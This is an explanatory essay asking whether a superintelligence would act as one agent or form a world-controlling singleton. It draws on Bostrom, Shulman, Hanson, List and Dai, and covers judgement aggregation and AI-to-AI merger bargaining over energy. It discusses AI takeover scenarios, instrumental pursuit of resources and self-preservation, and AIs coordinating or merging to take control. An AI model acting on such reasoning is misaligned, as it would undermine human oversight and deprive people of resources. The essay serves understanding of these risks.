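# Would a superintelligence be one mind, and would it compete with people for energy?

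## What do "one mind" and "singleton" mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the cognitive performance of humans, or of large human organisations, in nearly every domain. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect a superintelligence to act as a single agent even if it consists of millions of running programs, and expect that agent, or an alliance of several, to end up in control of the world. Others expect many separate systems that trade, compete and keep one another in check. The disagreement matters for people partly because computers use energy and land, which people also need.

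### The basic terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He deliberately left open whether it is conscious and what it consists of (a digital computer, a network of computers, even cultured brain tissue). He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual could, they are worse than a single brain at many tasks; the scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation, for example.

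Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. They have in mind a system that can at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They chose this bar partly to avoid defining where an individual stops and a collective begins, and they allow that one superintelligence may be a collective of millions of instances. Bostrom had used the term "collective superintelligence" for this kind of system in 2014. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes it as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Calling a system "a superintelligence" therefore doesn't specify how many minds it contains.

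An instance is one running copy of an AI model. The model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. An operator can start many instances from one file at once and give each a different task. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can also copy an instance's memory, so that the copy starts with everything the original had learned, and can pause, back up and restart an instance at will.

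Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it limits how many instances can run at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times each year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together these multiply to roughly 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten years of growth at that rate would be enough to run ten billion instances for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. A decade of unbroken tenfold growth is a large assumption, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that each factor is uncertain. Still, a small fraction of that growth would be enough for a superintelligence to exist as a population of copies from the start.

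An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), the philosopher Christian List says an agent has three things: states that represent how things are (its "beliefs"), states that represent how it would like things to be (its "desires"), and a capacity to act on its desires in the light of its beliefs. Cats, robots and people qualify. A thermostat arguably does too, though calling it an agent explains nothing that its wiring doesn't. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares this definition with a practical test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a thing is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals is a good way to predict what it does. A volcano fails that test. Neither the definition nor the test requires an agent to have a single body or any feeling.

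### Three kinds of unity

People who ask whether a system is "one mind" may be asking about any of three properties. Physical unity means the parts form one connected body or machine. Unity of agency means the parts act on one consistent set of goals and plans. Unity of consciousness means there is a single subject of experience, as when someone smells toast and hears a kettle as parts of one experience. Healthy humans have all three, so it is easy to assume that the three always occur together.

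A firm has unity of agency without a single body. Its staff, buildings and bank accounts may be spread across several continents, but economists explain its market behaviour by treating it as one actor that pursues profit. List argues that if social scientists cannot make sense of an organisation's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, they have a provisional reason to think it really has goals, much as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Directors may disagree for years over strategy, and the firm still counts as one agent as long as its overall behaviour is best explained that way. Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent. Workers on strike act together and share an intention, but each worker still decides individually, and there is no additional agent whose behaviour needs explaining. List accepts that if a theory could explain firms' behaviour without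 corporate goals, this reason for believing in those goals would disappear.

It is much harder to say whether a firm is conscious. List separates awareness, which means having information and being able to use it, from experience, which is what it feels like to see red or be in pain. An organisation such as the FBI can plainly be aware of a fact in an investigation, but philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can have experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because physical criteria broad enough to include small mammals and clever aliens would include it too. List tentatively disagrees. He relies on integrated information theory, a disputed theory that ties consciousness to the way a system integrates information, and concludes that group agents may well have no experience. A reply, *What it might be like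 to be a group agent*, argues that he rejects the idea too quickly and that groups could in principle integrate information to the degree required. Intuition is a poor guide here. In one survey that List cites, participants were much readier to ascribe intentions to groups than feelings, but a later study suggested that this reaction varies with culture. Economists can treat a firm as an agent without settling whether it is conscious.

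An ant colony can act as one agent without a board or a chief executive. When colonies of some species lose their nest, scouts inspect nearby cavities and recruit nestmates, more quickly to a good site than to a poor one. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, the whole colony moves there. The colony usually ends up somewhere suitable, though few if any of its ants have compared the candidates. Biologists often call such a colony a superorganism, a group whose members sacrifice their own interests or lives for the aims of the whole. Most workers never breed, and many die defending the nest. Employees seldom go that far for a company. A group can therefore behave as one agent whether its members have largely given up their separate interests, as worker ants have, or kept them, as employees who work for pay do.

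Split-brain patients have one body, but it is unclear whether they have one consciousness. To control their severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their co-workers flashed pictures to one side of where these patients were looking, so that only one hemisphere received them. When the right hemisphere received a picture, the patient would typically report seeing nothing, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, yet could pick out the matching object with the left hand. Some philosophers infer that these patients have two streams of consciousness. Others hold that they still have one, oddly divided, and later experiments found that some patients could report more of what the right hemisphere received than the classic account allows. Outside the laboratory,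 most of these patients act as one person with one set of plans.

The same separations can arise in AI. A single data centre may run thousands of instances for customers whose interests conflict, so one physical installation need not be one agent. Instances on different continents may all work on one plan. If the concern is who controls territory and power stations, unity of agency is what counts. A well-coordinated set of programs with no conscious experience could take over an electricity grid, and a conscious system whose parts worked against each other might fail to. "Would a superintelligence be one mind?" is therefore mainly a question about unity of agency. A system with unity of agency is a unified agent, whatever its internal structure. Consciousness bears more on what people might owe such a system.

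### What a singleton is

A unified agent need not be in charge of anything, so control requires a term of its own. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a short paper that appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006, used "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include two in particular:

1. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
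2. It can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The definition does not mention AI, so a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. An ordinary world government might not qualify if, for instance, there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. A singleton also does not have to manage everything. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that the world's inhabitants hardly notice from day to day. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

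On his account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, or stop a race to colonise space from using up the resources the competitors wanted. The same concentration of power makes a bad singleton dangerous. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals may overtake it, its citizens may leave, and better-run neighbours serve as an example. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because it has no rivals or neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

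Bostrom also uses the word "agency" very broadly. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, he would count the cultures and their common values together as a singleton. That is doubtful by List's standard. Shared goals do not make strikers a group agent, and they probably would not make civilisations one either, unless something also coordinated what the civilisations did. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thought more likely true than not. He pointed to the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. This is weak evidence, since a trend towards fewer and larger units could stop at a handful. He also argued that better surveillance and lie detection would help a singleton form, while cryptography might hinder one that relied on strong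 central control. Because he defines a singleton so broadly, a federation of human states would also make the hypothesis true, so someone can accept it without accepting that a machine will rule.

A future with superintelligence is called unipolar if a single superintelligent agent shapes it and multipolar if several do. The blog essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) makes much the same distinction, then divides multipolar futures by the number of AIs. These range from an "AI oligopoly" of a few systems in a semi-stable balance, which game theory can describe, to a world of almost countless AIs, which economics and evolutionary biology can describe better.

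### Two independent questions

Whether a superintelligence is a unified agent and whether the world has a singleton are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

| | The world has a singleton | The world has no singleton |
|---|---|---|
| **Each superintelligence is a unified agent** | One AI improves itself far faster than its competitors and takes control of the world | A few AIs, each running as millions of cooperating instances, hold one another in balance |
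| **Superintelligence exists only in a collective of many agents** | A world republic governs a population of AIs and people who have different goals | Specialist AIs with different owners trade in a market, and no authority stands above them all |

According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, most writing about superintelligence has assumed the first world, at the top left. The second is the same essay's oligopoly, made up of what Genewein and colleagues call "super-collectives". Each is a very large group of similar instances that constantly share knowledge and cooperate closely with one another. However unified each collective is, there are still several of them. For the market at the bottom right, Genewein and colleagues describe a fluid mix of specialist and generalist systems that organise themselves through competition. Robin Hanson's earlier book *The Age of Em* describes a related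 world, an economy of software copies of human minds.

The world republic counts as a singleton because the definition requires only a single agency at the top. That agency needs to settle a limited set of matters, including security and territory, and the agents beneath it can disagree about the rest. A coalition can also be a singleton. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* summarises one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which the leading American AI joins forces with its Chinese rival and the two divide the world. If either could still break the agreement and fight, they would be two powers with a treaty rather than a singleton.

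### The claims to test

The fear that a superintelligence would take the energy people live on usually rests on a chain of four claims:

1. The parts of a superintelligence act as one agent.
2. That agent gains control of the world.
3. It needs resources that people also need.
4. People lose those resources.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a well-known argument for the later links. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete control of the world, and use it to form a singleton. He also claims that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, so we can't assume that the singleton would care about people. Instrumental convergence links goals to energy. Genewein and colleagues define it as the tendency of agents to pursue generally useful things, such as resources and self-preservation,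 whatever their final goals are.

Each link can fail while others hold. The first fails if the instances work against each other, though a coalition or a government could still gain control over them and everyone else. The second fails if rivals of similar strength stop even a perfectly unified agent from gaining control. The third can fail if a system needs little energy compared with the supply, or draws it from places where people do not live. The fourth can fail even under an all-powerful singleton that wants a great deal of energy, if its goals include leaving people enough, although their property would then exist at its whim, as *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* puts it.

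The fourth claim can also come true without the first two. Even if many AIs competed in a market, with none in control and none colluding, buyers with more money could still bid up the price of electricity and land until people could no longer afford them.

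## Why might a superintelligence made of many parts act as one?

Several mechanisms could lead the parts of a superintelligence to act as one agent. The parts may share goals because they are copies of each other. They may pool what they know far faster than people can. A central part may direct the others and replace them. Systems whose parts work against each other may also lose out to systems whose parts cooperate. Each mechanism rests on a premise that could be false.

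### Copying, communication and central direction

A thousand instances started from the same model weights all have the same dispositions. If training has given the model a goal, every instance has that goal from the start, and nobody needs to persuade or pay them to pursue it. Human organisations, by contrast, spend heavily on recruitment, salaries and supervision because their staff arrive with goals of their own.

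The argument that copies of an AI would act as one assumes that their goal is about the world and doesn't refer to the particular copy that holds it. A thousand instances that all want a certain bridge built want the same thing, but if each wants "my own continued operation", they want a thousand different things, because "my" refers to a different instance each time. Philosophers call such goals indexical. Identical twins can compete for the same reason, despite having the same genes. Different instructions can also divide instances with the same weights, as when one bargains for a buyer and another for the seller.

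Even copies with the same goal can fail to coordinate. Two drivers who meet head-on both want to avoid a crash, but they will crash if one swerves left and the other right. They need a convention or a signal, which fast communication can help provide. Genewein and colleagues point out that current language models can take in several books in seconds. A human manager, by contrast, may learn about a year of someone's work from a two-page summary. Instances of the same model can also share more than text. Each can work out how its experience would change the weights, and the system can average those changes and apply the result to every copy. What one instance learns then reaches all of them without anyone writing it down.

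A fast channel helps only if it carries the right information and the recipients use that information well. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), a paper on groups of language-model agents, argues that more capable agents do not necessarily form a more capable collective. The members may together hold every fact they need but fail because they never combine those facts. They may also accept an unsupported claim, or count one piece of evidence several times because several members repeat it. Psychologists study the first failure with "hidden profile" experiments, in which each person receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. Groups often discuss the shared facts and miss the answer that the private ones would have revealed. Genewein and colleagues add that recorded experience can be a poor guide to decision-making. A recording may show which treatment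 a doctor chose but omit the symptom that prompted the choice.

Many parts could act as one if a centre collected their information and decided for all of them. Large human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can't hold ten thousand conversations, and each layer loses some detail. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the chief executive of a collective of AGIs could quite literally talk to every employee. They define AGIs (artificial general intelligences) as systems roughly as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. In the most centralised version, all the employees are copies of one base agent. The centre could also pause an employee, restore it to an earlier state, or replace it with a copy of a better one.

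This works only if the centre can recognise bad work and keep control of its communication channels. If the workers are as capable as the centre, checking a result may take almost as much computation as producing it. Genewein and colleagues list two unsolved problems that any such collective would face. In a persuasion cascade, a misleading but convincing message spreads from agent to agent. Under Byzantine influence, some members send false or conflicting messages to the rest. Copies may be especially vulnerable, since a message that fools one will probably fool the others. Distance also weakens the centre's control, because signals take time to arrive.

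Competition could lead many parts to act as one without anyone planning it. If two divisions of an automated company bid against each other for the same electricity, they raise the price the company pays, and a better coordinated rival can spend the difference on more computers. If competition is harsh enough, systems with less internal waste should eventually outnumber the others. Genewein and colleagues think group agents such as fully automated corporations could emerge from market dynamics in this way, partly because specialists have to coordinate with one another. The argument assumes that the benefits of coordination outweigh its drawbacks. Competition also favours coordination by any means, including contracts between agents with different goals, and well-coordinated companies can keep competing indefinitely without only one surviving.

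### Why voting is not enough

Parts that share a goal will still disagree about facts if they have seen different evidence. If they combine their judgements by majority vote, the collective can end up with beliefs that contradict one another.

Suppose three parts of an AI system must decide whether a site is suitable for a data centre. All three accept that the site is suitable if and only if it has enough power (P) and enough cooling water (Q).

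| | P: enough power | Q: enough water | P and Q: suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Part 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Part 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each part is consistent, but the majority accepts that there is enough power and enough water and still rejects the site. A system that acted on all three results might sign contracts for electricity and water and then refuse to build. By the definition of an agent given earlier, the system's "beliefs" are defective, and better reasoning by its parts would not fix them.

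Legal scholars call the same pattern the doctrinal paradox when it occurs in courts with several judges. According to List, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that any group can run into it when trying to reach collective judgements based on reasons, and called the general problem the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) describe it as one instance of a theorem they had proved two years earlier, which shows that no procedure can meet certain minimal conditions and also produce consistent collective judgements in every case.

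The problem also arises with quantities. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. Each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. The average estimates don't match either.

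Dietrich and List prove that no rule for combining judgements can satisfy all of these conditions:

1. It accepts every possible combination of individually consistent judgements.
2. Its results are always consistent.
3. It treats all members alike.
4. When two overall views divide the group, it favours neither view in advance.
5. It settles each question using only the members' answers to that question.
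6. If a member switches to the group's view, the group's view stays the same.

The proof applies whenever three or more answers are inconsistent together but would be consistent if any one were dropped. "Enough power", "enough water" and "unsuitable" form such a set. Dietrich and List consider conditions 5 and 6 the most open to challenge. It is odd to ignore members' views on power and water when deciding whether the site is suitable.

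A group that gives up condition 5 can vote on power and water and deduce the rest. In the example, it then judges the site suitable, although two of its three parts disagree. Another option is to choose the consistent set of answers that has the fewest disagreements with the parts' own answers. Here that produces a three-way tie, because adopting all of any one part's answers creates four disagreements, so the group also needs a way to break ties. Giving up condition 3 would let one part decide for all. The group's answers would then be consistent if that part's were, but what the other parts know would be wasted unless they shared their evidence first.

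Deducing the answer from votes on power and water can give a part a reason to lie. Part 2 believes the site will run short of water. If it falsely claims there is too little power as well, the vote on power changes and the group rejects the site, as part 2 thinks it should. Dietrich and List prove that, for linked questions like these, no rule that satisfies conditions 1 to 4 is completely safe from such manipulation. This is true even when the parts share goals, since part 2 may want the project to succeed as much as the others do and lie because it thinks they are about to make a mistake. It would do better to show them its data on the water supply, so communication can help where copying alone can't.

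Identical copies also miss the accuracy that comes from combining independent judgments. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A thousand identical copies that read the same report and reach the same conclusion are still right only 80% of the time. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a collective of near-identical language models, perhaps with different instructions, could benefit from diversity as human groups do.

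To behave consistently, a system needs more than a vote. It needs a record of its conclusions, a procedure for comparing them and revising some when they conflict, and a way to get its parts to act on the result even when they would have decided differently. An AI system could do this with a shared memory and an instance that checks it, or with a single instance that reads all the evidence. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) summarises List and Pettit's book on group agency, in which a group can be an agent even if its members don't have the same beliefs or desires. The group that approves the data centre likewise reaches a conclusion that most of its parts reject.

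Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from such cases. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes List's view as realist, meaning that firms, courts and states really are agents. It contrasts this with the view of the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act and that talk of collective action is at most shorthand. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the discursive dilemma and concludes that the dilemma concerns the design of institutions and gives no evidence of group minds. Someone worried about who controls a power grid doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a set of programs that reliably keeps to one consistent plan is equally hard to oppose whether or not it counts as an agent.

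### Shulman's superorganisms

The most detailed case for unity among copies predates modern language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered hypothetical programs that would reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. He argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the group's sake.

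Shulman's argument starts from the fact that people's productivity varies, because they get tired, distracted and bored, and they sleep. The owner of an emulation could save its state at its daily best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. If a job required background knowledge, the owner could let one copy acquire it and then save a new state. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape this arrangement, but a member of a superorganism would go along with it.

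Experiments could raise productivity further. The group could use different methods to teach the same material to thousands or millions of copies, keep the best learners as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way. Most would probably damage the mind, but a few might improve it, and the group could copy those improvements freely.

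Similar techniques could produce loyalty. The group would put copies of a saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the running software directly. Once it trusted a state, it could make any number of copies with the same motives. Their experiences would gradually change them, so each would work for a limited period and then be replaced by a fresh copy. A government could staff its police, army and bureaucracy this way without the officials' values drifting apart. Shulman noted that such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

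Shulman thought that some human minds would agree to be deleted. Some people believe that a sufficiently similar successor preserves what matters in survival. He cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more of them favoured the view that the person survives than the view that the person dies. Other people would accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death for a country. Selfish emulations might also become more willing to be deleted, because one that expects to split into two and cares equally about both successors has a reason to make them care equally about each other.

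Competition would then favour superorganisms. People would keep copying emulations as long as a copy could earn more than the rent on its hardware, so wages would fall towards that rent. Even a modest advantage would then let a superorganism outbid self-interested emulations for the computers they needed to exist. A superorganism could also stop its own members from copying themselves too often, which would protect its profits without patents or courts. A country could ban such groups, but Shulman thought that economies of emulations might double in size every few weeks, so the ban could soon leave that country far behind a rival that allowed them.

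Shulman's most striking example is a standoff between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. If those inhabitants were self-interested individuals, each would face a 90% chance of death. Shulman argued that a superorganism could regard the same losses as routine, because it deletes members every day and could replace the dead once it had built new hardware from the spoils. He may underestimate the damage to the superorganism. Retaliation could destroy power stations and factories as well as copies, and an attacker that had miscalculated might not recover. Still, the example shows that nuclear deterrence relies partly on people's attachment to their own lives, which copied minds might not share.

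Shulman also described how superorganisms that distrusted each other could enforce an agreement. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside a program whose code everyone could examine. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and regular resets to a saved state would stop them from taking secrets back to their own side. He suggested that many superorganisms could join such a system until it amounted to a singleton.

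### Hanson's objections and AI models

The economist Robin Hanson replied in his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that agents with shared values can coordinate somewhat better, but doubted that the advantage was large enough to justify keeping their values the same. Some of his objections apply to AI models better than others do.

Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that each part of the mind could consult. He argued that in a large mind, values may be tangled up with everything else. As parts adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. This objection is much weaker when the weights are frozen after training, as they usually are in current models, because an operator can copy the values without finding them by copying all the weights. Shulman's remedy for drift,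 starting a fresh instance for each task, is already routine. The objection could become stronger if AI systems kept learning while they worked, which Genewein and colleagues name as a major research goal, because their weights would then diverge a little every day. Even with frozen weights, notes that an agent carries from one task to the next could gradually change how it behaves.

Hanson also worried about innovation. If copies adapt to different jobs, it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that insists on a single version must then use the copy that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than the best specialist at that job. AI models partly avoid this problem because instances with the same architecture can share and average their weight changes, but a neural network can lose old skills as it acquires new ones. A developer might therefore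 still prefer several specialised versions, and could not assume that they would all keep the same goals.

A third objection depends more on human biology. Evolution and culture have long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams, so Hanson thought that pushing them further towards total loyalty would make them worse in some other way, perhaps less mentally agile. AI models did not evolve in human tribes, and it is unclear whether they face the same trade-off. They might face a similar one if, for example, training a model to defer to a centre made it less likely to point out the centre's mistakes.

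Hanson thought that emulations could cheaply get most of the gains Shulman described by using property rights, contracts and trade, as people have long done to coordinate. An emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy would receive certain resources and would end when it could no longer pay its way. Hanson argued that superorganisms would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from outsiders, and that extending those rights to dealings between copies would cost little. His argument carries over well to AI systems with different owners, which could trade on similar terms. Contracts are less convenient within a single closely connected task. Economists think firms exist partly because negotiating a separate deal for every small job is costly, and a thousand instances writing one program together might exchange unfinished work every few seconds. Fast communication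 would make both central planning and bargaining easier, so it does not settle which of the two the instances would use.

Hanson's main concern was scale. Values are usually more closely aligned within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. If copying made it easier to share values, he would expect somewhat larger organisations, but he saw no reason for them to keep growing until one covered the world. He conceded that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would agree more easily and so coordinate a bit better.

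That concession matters more for AI models than it did for emulations. A trained human mind can do a limited range of jobs well, but a single general-purpose model can write software, translate contracts and work on mathematics. Copies of one model could therefore do a large share of an economy's cognitive work. Hanson's doubt about a single worldwide organisation still applies, because different developers train different models, and copying one model does not unite it with another. Agents with different goals would have to unite some other way, such as by merging.

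### The comparison with cells in a body

Some AI researchers expect a more radical change, in which the parts of a superintelligence stop being full agents. They compare it to what biologists call a major transition in individuality. Cells that once lived and reproduced on their own came to depend on one another, until natural selection acted largely on the whole body. Ants went through a similar change when they began living in colonies.

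Human organisations are limited by how slowly people exchange information through speech and writing. Each person therefore needs a complete set of basic abilities, such as perception, memory, planning and a sense of what to do next. AI systems could divide these abilities among many programs. One program might load a skill when it needed it, use a memory stored elsewhere, or receive another program's internal data directly rather than in words. Many parts could then work well without being able to survive or choose goals on their own.

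The parts would not have to be alike. A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same person have almost identical genes but look different and do different jobs. A superintelligence could likewise have enormous numbers of specialized parts while reserving a few powers for the whole, such as setting goals, owning resources and deciding which parts to copy or change. A part that regained those powers and pursued its own goals would resemble a cancer, and the system would need something like an immune system to find and stop it.

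On this account, being an individual is a matter of degree. A specialist part may have a history and skills that no other part has. But if the wider system can rewrite that part's memory and goals at any time, the part has little of the independence that matters for control. Humans differ because nobody can yet edit another person's mind at will.

The argument relies on strong competition and on the assumption that a single system can provide internally all the benefits of independent minds. If its internal scientists, critics and rivals are as useful as outside ones, it has little economic reason to keep outsiders around. Separate agents keep an advantage if they notice mistakes that the system could never have found by itself, or do some jobs better because they are independent. Nobody has measured how large that advantage would be for advanced AI. In nature, the success of one species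 also tends to create opportunities for others, such as predators and parasites, which helps explain why no single organism has taken over.

Biology offers better evidence that parts can combine into larger individuals than that everything would combine into one. Cells in a body cooperate partly because nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg, so copies of a single model resemble them more closely than systems from rival developers do. Even so, cancer still occurs after hundreds of millions of years of evolution against it. The transition to multicellular life also produced countless separate bodies that compete with one another, and bacteria still thrive around and inside them.

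## Could separately built superintelligences merge?

Copies of one model may share goals from the start, but AIs from rival developers probably would not. They could still become one agent if they agreed to hand everything over to a single successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. In *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing list post, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AIs might find this more efficient than dealing with one another separately.

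Dai compared AIs to companies that want to cooperate. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates what economists call agency costs, because the merged company's staff have interests of their own and its owners have to keep supervising them. Two AIs would face the same choice, but merging could have much smaller drawbacks for them. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals, check during construction that it will do so, and then transfer all their information and property to it. An AI whose only goal is the agreed compromise needs no supervision.

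Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. He later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AIs would probably coordinate more easily than people can, and on a larger scale.

### The compromise as a formula

A weighted average of goals has an exact meaning in decision theory. Put an AI's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Another outcome has a utility of 0.7 if the AI is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. The expected utility of any gamble is then the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together. If A and B are the utilities that the two original AIs assign to an outcome, the successor's utility is

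U = wA + (1 − w)B

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the successor serves only the first AI, and at w = 0 only the second.

The successor could in principle combine the goals in some other way, such as by multiplying them. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that it has to add them if four conditions hold:

1. Each original AI ranks gambles by their expected utility.
2. The successor does too.
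3. All of them agree on the probabilities.
4. If both original AIs find one gamble at least as good as another, so does the successor, and if one of them also strictly prefers it, the successor strictly prefers it.

Mongin (1994) states a version that requires only that the successor be indifferent whenever all the original parties are. The result is still a weighted sum, but the weights need not be positive.

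*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum by comparing two gambles. Suppose each AI wants a power station and doesn't care whether the other gets one. In the first gamble, a fair coin decides whether both get a station or neither does. In the second, the coin decides which one of them gets a station. Each AI has a 50% chance of a station either way, so each is indifferent, and by condition 4 the successor is indifferent too. If the successor gives "neither" a utility of zero, half its utility for "both" must equal half its utility for "only the first AI" plus half for "only the second". Its utility for "both" is therefore the sum of the other two utilities. A successor that cared about equality might prefer the first gamble, because the second always leaves one AI with nothing, but the four conditions rule out that preference.

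The theorem doesn't determine what w should be. Setting w = 0.5 doesn't automatically mean equal treatment, because each AI's scale depends on which outcomes it counts as best and worst.

Dai suggested that minds that can modify themselves could merge without becoming a single machine, by each adopting the same combined goal. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between civilisations too far apart to communicate, likewise argues that the parties get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their goals.

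### War, division or merger

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both claim the same 100 units of energy. A war would destroy 20 units and leave the other 80 to the winner. A would win with probability 0.6, and each AI values energy in proportion to how much it gets. War is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 units to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 units to B.

If they divide the energy peacefully and A receives x units, A gains if x is more than 48. B gains if 100 − x is more than 32, so x must be less than 68. Any split that gives A between 48 and 68 units therefore benefits both. This range is 20 units wide, which is the amount the war would have destroyed. The AIs still have to choose a point within it, and several rules look reasonable.

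| Rule | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| **A gains almost the whole surplus** | Just under 68 | Just over 32 |
| **Shares match the chances of winning** | 60 | 40 |
| **Each gains half the surplus** | 58 | 42 |
| **Equal shares** | 50 | 50 |
| **B gains almost the whole surplus** | Just over 48 | Just under 52 |

*Value handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes a popular version of the argument by the blogger Scott Alexander. In his example, an AI built by humans wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an AI from the Andromeda galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. War would divert resources into weapons and could leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. The loser might destroy everything rather than give in. If both AIs could predict who would win, they would have little reason to fight. Alexander suggests they could instead merge into a superintelligence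 that holds both sets of values, weighted by each AI's strength or chance of victory.

However, giving A's goal a weight of 60% doesn't give it 60% of the energy. In the example, a successor with w = 0.6 maximises 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), which simplifies to 40 + 0.2x. This rises with every unit that goes to A's goal, so the successor spends all 100 units on it, and B would do better to fight. At w = 0.5 every division of the energy scores the same, and no weight makes the successor prefer a 60–40 split to every other.

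The problem disappears if extra energy matters less to an AI the more it already has. Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of its energy. A weight of 0.5 gives a 50–50 split, and a weight of 0.6 gives A about 69 units and B about 31. Both AIs also have more reason to avoid war, because they prefer a safe share to a gamble with the same average. A would now accept any share above 28.8 units, and B any share above 12.8.

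Dai himself described a harder case in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), where one AI succeeds only if paperclips fill at least 60% of the universe, and another needs the same for staples. They can't both succeed, but both can fail if they fight or divide the universe equally. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the other goal, knowing this in advance, would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but a successor that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two options. Dai inferred that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into one that is "irrational" by the usual standard. They could avoid this by tossing the coin themselves, under binding rules, and building a successor with only the winner's goal.

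### Reaching a deal and keeping it

Merging can enforce an agreement, but the AIs have to reach one first. Each could try to gain an advantage by binding itself to reject any offer that gives it less than nearly all of the surplus. If both did so, they would end up in a war that neither wanted. They could instead follow a formal rule, such as the mathematician John Nash's 1950 proposal that two bargainers maximise the product of their gains over having no deal. Here that means maximising (x − 48)(68 − x), which gives A 58 units. A might prefer shares that match each side's chance of winning, which would give it 60, so the AIs could end up bargaining over the rule. But the two rules differ by only two units and a war would destroy 20, so both AIs would be better off tossing a coin between the rules than fighting.

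Rational parties can fail to settle even when war is costly. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that essentially two mechanisms can explain this. States may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Two states may also be unable to commit credibly to a bargain they would both prefer to war.

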